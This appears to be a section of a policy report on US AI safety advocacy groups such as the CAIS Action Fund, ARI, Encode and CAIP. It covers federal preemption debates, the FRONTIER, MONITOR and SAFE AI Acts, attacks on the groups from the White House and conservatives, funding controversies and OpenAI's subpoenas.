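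In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urged safety groups to accept fairly broad preemption in exchange for narrow but strong federal rules on frontier AI. He wrote this before the 2026 drafts appeared. He also criticized safety groups for rejecting a federal draft, most likely the Great American AI Act, which offered a version of this trade.

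Leicht argues that unions and child-safety groups will help to defeat a general ban on state laws because it threatens laws they care about, but that they have much less reason to fight for rules on bioweapons or loss of control. He expects that as voters worry more about AI, jobs and children will dominate the debate and negotiators will cut the frontier safety clauses first. Super PACs could speed this up by attacking clauses that few voters notice. He concludes that safety groups should bargain while they still have something to offer.

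ARI replies that the draft offered too little. It says it would not oppose a federal framework just for being modest, but this one had "no substantive requirements for model safety" and would have stopped states from adding any. Leicht's own demands had been fairly high. He thought that copying California's SB 53 into federal law would not be enough, and wanted at least light testing before release or some regulation of AI companies as a whole.

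In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would be harmful overall unless Congress fixed its preemption provisions.

Later events weakened part of Leicht's argument. He doubted that alarming incidents would help frontier safety, but Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. Opposing the June draft did not end the negotiations either. Trahan and Obernolte returned about seven weeks later with the FRONTIER Act, which had narrower preemption and stronger audits. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Leicht calling it "a good bill." His larger worry still applies, because Congress has not passed any such law.

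### Who backs the late-2026 bills?

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Commerce Department official. Calvin of Encode called it "very much a step in the right direction" but said important issues remained.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, which welcomed the government's power to halt a deployment but objected that developers would make the first decision on releasing a dangerous model. Preemption would begin immediately, while the auditing system would take years to build. Preemption would also have no end date, whereas the June draft limited it to three years.

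In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They disagreed about how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic is a major donor to Carson's Public First Action, but that does not show that ARI supports the company's bill.

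By early December, Congress had three main proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has been revised again and no longer overrides stronger state laws, which removes much of ARI's objection. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to CAIP's old idea of permits. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms their models cause.

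Encode and ARI commented on the FRONTIER Act in July, before its latest revision. The Action Fund has no known position on that bill. None of the three groups appears to have publicly endorsed the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act.

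## How have lawmakers and critics judged these groups?

Critics of AI safety advocacy usually attack its donors or Encode and rarely mention the Action Fund, but two criticisms do name it. In February 2024 Politico reported complaints that AI safety lobbyists were distracting Congress, and some supporters of AI safety worry that the Action Fund's focus on national security feeds rivalry with China. In 2024, leading lawmakers doubted the case for strict AI safety laws. By 2026 members of both parties were writing AI safety bills, and some had publicly listed ARI or Encode as supporters.

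### Billionaires' money and the AI industry

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress might give AI only one burst of attention, so choosing the wrong subject would be a serious mistake.

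Critics also suspected that the proposed rules would protect big AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench them. The donors' ties to the industry made the suspicion more plausible. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz said any returns would go back into philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare startups.

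That article mentioned CAIS, the charity, only in passing, as an Open Philanthropy grantee that had organized a public letter on extinction risk. Four months later, Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024) reported the charge against the lobbying groups. It named CAIP and CAIS together, quoted Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund, and said critics saw the lobbying as a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. It also said each group had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023, which would be most of what the Action Fund spent all year.

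The groups' later conflicts with AI companies are hard to reconcile with the claim of a smokescreen. The Action Fund and Encode sponsored SB 1047 over the opposition of OpenAI and Meta. Encode fought OpenAI's corporate restructuring, and the Action Fund publicly criticized the head of Nvidia. OpenAI's president then helped finance a super PAC that opposes the kind of regulation these groups want.

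A company can oppose a rule and still gain from it if the rule hurts smaller rivals more, so these conflicts don't fully rebut Raji's objection. But SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, a condition Levine's argument depends on. CAIP's permit system was more vulnerable to Raji's objection.

Anthropic is a harder case, because of its large gift to Brad Carson's Public First Action. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a broader charge in the Washington Examiner that the company's allies back organizations that warn about AI. Some people who fear AI have a similar complaint. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. (This is not the Tristan Williams who worked at CAIP.)

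Dan Hendrycks has written in the same publication that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe of blissful AIs. That makes him an unlikely front man for Anthropic or effective altruism, and no public record shows Anthropic money going to the Action Fund.

ARI and Encode both campaign on chatbots that hurt children, so the charge that these groups divert Congress from present harms does not fit them. Encode endorsed the AI LEAD Act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced the bill, which would let people harmed by AI products sue the companies that make them. Encode also supported the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against sexual deepfakes.

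The charge fits the Action Fund better, since its priorities include neither job losses nor discrimination, but such a small group is unlikely to have drawn Congress's attention away from those subjects. The divide that Politico described in 2023 has lasted. Gage (2026) still treats "AI Safety" and "AI Ethics" as separate camps in *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics.

### How Congress responded

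By spring 2024 some lawmakers had grown less worried about advanced AI. Politico attributed this partly to a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told Congress that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI task force, he wanted more than a general fear of advanced models before he would legislate. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he told Politico. The task force's chair, Jay Obernolte, called licensing the wrong path and joked about an army of evil robots.

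The two men's later records are more favorable to the safety groups. Lieu and seven other House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to the House Select Committee on China. Chip smuggling is the sort of specific harm he had wanted addressed, so his sponsorship supports the Action Fund's decision to concentrate on it. There is no public evidence that the Action Fund persuaded him, and his support for the bill doesn't mean he now accepts the broader warnings about frontier AI.

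Obernolte moved further. By July 2026 he had co-authored the FRONTIER Act, although it doesn't require the licensing he rejected in 2024. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model probably changed more minds in Washington than any advocacy group did.

#### CAIP's own account of its results

CAIP's former staff credit it with 406 meetings and three sets of edits that congressional offices accepted. They say the edits gave a safety office more power, protected the financial independence of safety officials and gave new authority to agencies able to use it. They also cite eight briefings that reached more than 150 congressional staffers, and endorsements of about a dozen bills. Three sponsors quoted CAIP in their press releases, and the House science committee linked to its endorsements of several bills.

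One of the two congressional candidates CAIP endorsed, New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments. CAIP's staff thought his letter echoed wording from their candidate survey.

Outsiders could check the press releases and the committee's links, but not the edits. The resemblance in Kean's letter could have other causes, since many groups were asking about the same commitments. CAIP clearly gained access to Congress, and some offices found its name useful, but it's much less clear that the group changed what Congress did.

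#### Who has publicly named the other groups?

ARI and Encode have the stronger public record in Congress. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by Sen. Blackburn's office in April 2026, listed both as supporters of her draft AI bill and quoted Carson and Encode's Sunny Gandhi. The draft would make the government's AI testing center permanent and provide for collecting reports of AI incidents, among many other things. Blackburn, a conservative Republican, advertised the two groups' support even though other conservatives call them left-wing or "doomer".

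The list of supporters doesn't name the Action Fund, though it ends with "and more". The clearest public credit for the Action Fund is a California State Senate press release that named it as a sponsor of SB 1047, which Democratic state senator Scott Wiener wrote.

Krovi's educational campaigns for the Action Fund leave less of a public record than endorsements do, which may explain part of the difference and makes the group's influence hard to judge. Endorsement lists are also limited evidence of influence, because sponsors use them to show broad support and seldom say who shaped the text.

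### Attacks from the White House and the right

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced the claim to the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with extreme AI risk. Weiss-Blatt argued that much of their money came from a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

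Sacks's claim about donors is partly right. It applies to the Action Fund by association, through Tallinn's grants, but the $1 billion covers research as well as advocacy.

Sacks had much weaker evidence that the spending changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, but many other differences between the two countries could explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns.

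#### The campaign of September 2026

The attacks became an official campaign in September 2026, after a former Anthropic employee's public resignation drew a lot of attention and several AI company leaders called for slower development. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that a Defense Department account had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and Sacks repeated his charge.

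If the aim was to calm the public, it seems to have failed. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll result also weakens Adelstein's reply, since many people by then shared the donors' main fear.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry-backed political groups, including the super PAC Leading the Future. Others had no known links to the industry.

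Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against OpenAI, and so has a stake in the argument. The analysis also began with accounts already spreading the attacks, so it is better at showing who amplified them than whether anyone coordinated them. Johnston concedes that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism too.

#### The Bull Moose Project's report

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, made the largest financial claim. According to the New York Post's summary of its report, donors centered on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. More than $611 million had gone to candidates, groups that hide their donors, and AI safety organizations such as the Future of Life Institute.

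The $5.9 billion is a poor measure of AI lobbying because Coefficient Giving also funds work on other causes, such as malaria and farm animals. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a critical commentary, noted that much of the report concerns political spending by Anthropic and people connected to it. It also pointed out that the Post quoted the head of Build American AI, an advocacy group, without saying that the group belongs to Leading the Future's network. The Bull Moose Project has its own political connections, including an address it shares with a conservative institute that Trump's former chief of staff oversees.

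#### The Examiner on Encode

The Washington Examiner's two reports from spring 2026 are more specific and rely largely on public records. One of them, *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, found that Encode gave $10,000 to Utah Republican Doug Fiefia's campaign on January 14, shortly before he introduced an AI safety bill in the state legislature. Encode then paid for a poll and sent mass text messages in support of the bill. The White House called the bill "unfixable".

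The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported similar efforts in Nebraska and Tennessee. Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other and together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March. Republicans introduced the bills in all three states.

The Examiner also pointed to the groups' funding and staff. Encode's founder said in 2023 that its main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. In 2024, Encode received $100,000 from a foundation run by major Democratic donors. Several employees had worked for Democrats. Encode's Adam Billen replied that the group is nonpartisan and had worked with Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on the Take It Down Act. The Secure AI Project said 91% of voters in each party supported the Utah bill,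 but the two groups had commissioned the polling.

The records show that the two groups worked together, but not that Encode bought the bill or that Fiefia would otherwise have opposed it. Still, a donation so close to a bill's introduction deserves scrutiny. The staff's past jobs have little bearing on the merits of a law requiring safety plans. The Action Fund had no reported role in any of the three campaigns, though two of its former lawyers now work at Encode.

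The same newspaper published a call to pass the Chip Security Act, the Action Fund's main cause. Conservatives who distrust AI regulation often support keeping American chips out of China, which is probably one reason the Action Fund has attracted so little hostility from the right.

#### A request to investigate foreign influence

In July 2026, Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on AI policy. Their letter (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026) names Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China who funds left-wing groups, and the Party for Socialism and Liberation. It does not name the Action Fund, CAIS, ARI, Encode or CAIP.

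One of its questions could cover the Action Fund. The lawmakers ask whether any organization that lobbies on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who represent foreign interests. The Action Fund lobbies on export controls, and Tallinn is Estonian. But a foreign donor's gift does not by itself make the recipient a foreign agent, and the lawmakers are concerned about money linked to hostile governments. They also complain that Chinese and Russian state media oppose export controls, which the Action Fund wants to strengthen.

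### OpenAI's subpoenas

According to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025), OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and, separately, Calvin personally in August 2025. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who objected to its plan to become a more conventional company. Encode had filed in support of Musk.

The subpoenas covered Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics, and said Musk neither funded Encode nor had anything to do with California's SB 53. Calvin also said OpenAI had tried to "gut" that bill by exempting companies that worked with the federal government on AI evaluations, as The Decoder reported.

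Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied any intimidation and called the subpoenas a routine part of the case. He pointed to Encode's support for Musk and said the group had not fully disclosed its funding, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk, its opponent in court, was funding Encode, which had taken his side. No evidence has emerged publicly that he was. But OpenAI's demands went well beyond that question. Johnston, who received a similar subpoena, said OpenAI wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and partner group the Midas Project had spoken to about the restructuring. A small nonprofit would find such a demand expensive and alarming even if OpenAI only wanted evidence.

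The dispute undermines the older charge that AI safety groups protect OpenAI. The subpoenas did not involve the Action Fund.

### Objections from supporters of AI safety

Some people who share the Action Fund's fears dislike its emphasis on national security. They worry that it mainly helps the United States dominate China and does little for safety. Some also distrust national security agencies because of their history, including American support for mass killings in Indonesia during the Cold War.

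Defenders answer that location verification is a narrow measure that enforces existing export rules, and that the government can present it as ordinary law enforcement without talk of an arms race. A larger American lead might also give US companies room to slow down and be careful. One critic accepted that delaying China could have this benefit, but feared that an aggressive attempt to contain China would make war more likely.

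The defense works well for location checks, which could even help verify a future agreement between the two countries. But the Action Fund has also requested offensive cyber capabilities for use against rival AI projects, and it earlier proposed making chips stop working in certain countries. Both are harder to describe as law enforcement.

Opponents of regulation can also use arguments about China. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* describes Wired's reporting that a marketing agency working for Build American AI has offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about Chinese technology. An office that hears constantly about the race with China may conclude that it should protect American chips, which the Action Fund would welcome, and avoid regulating American companies, which the Action Fund would not.

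#### Does anyone still speak frankly about catastrophe?

The complaint that frank advocacy ended with CAIP was already overstated in 2025. Carson spoke of "existential risks" from AI in December 2024, as MacKenzie reported for ARI. Mark Beall, the AI Policy Network's head of lobbying, has discussed loss of control in testimony to a House committee.

The complaint is weaker still in late 2026. The AI Policy Network's executive director, Daniel Colson, wrote openly about superintelligence and loss of control in a statement that Sen. Blackburn's office published. In October the Center for AI Safety (2026), the charity rather than the Action Fund, launched three campaigns to get online creators, musicians and others to speak out on AI safety. The Action Fund's public requests still use the language of national security.

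Lack of money may now be a bigger obstacle than reticence. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) surveyed groups that organize ordinary citizens and judged that they were badly underfunded and that there may be only a short time left to slow AI down. Gates has run such a group, and most of the organizations wrote their own descriptions, so the survey is also an appeal for support.

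CAIP's combination of blunt warnings and detailed draft laws is still rare, although Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act has brought an idea similar to CAIP's permits to Congress.
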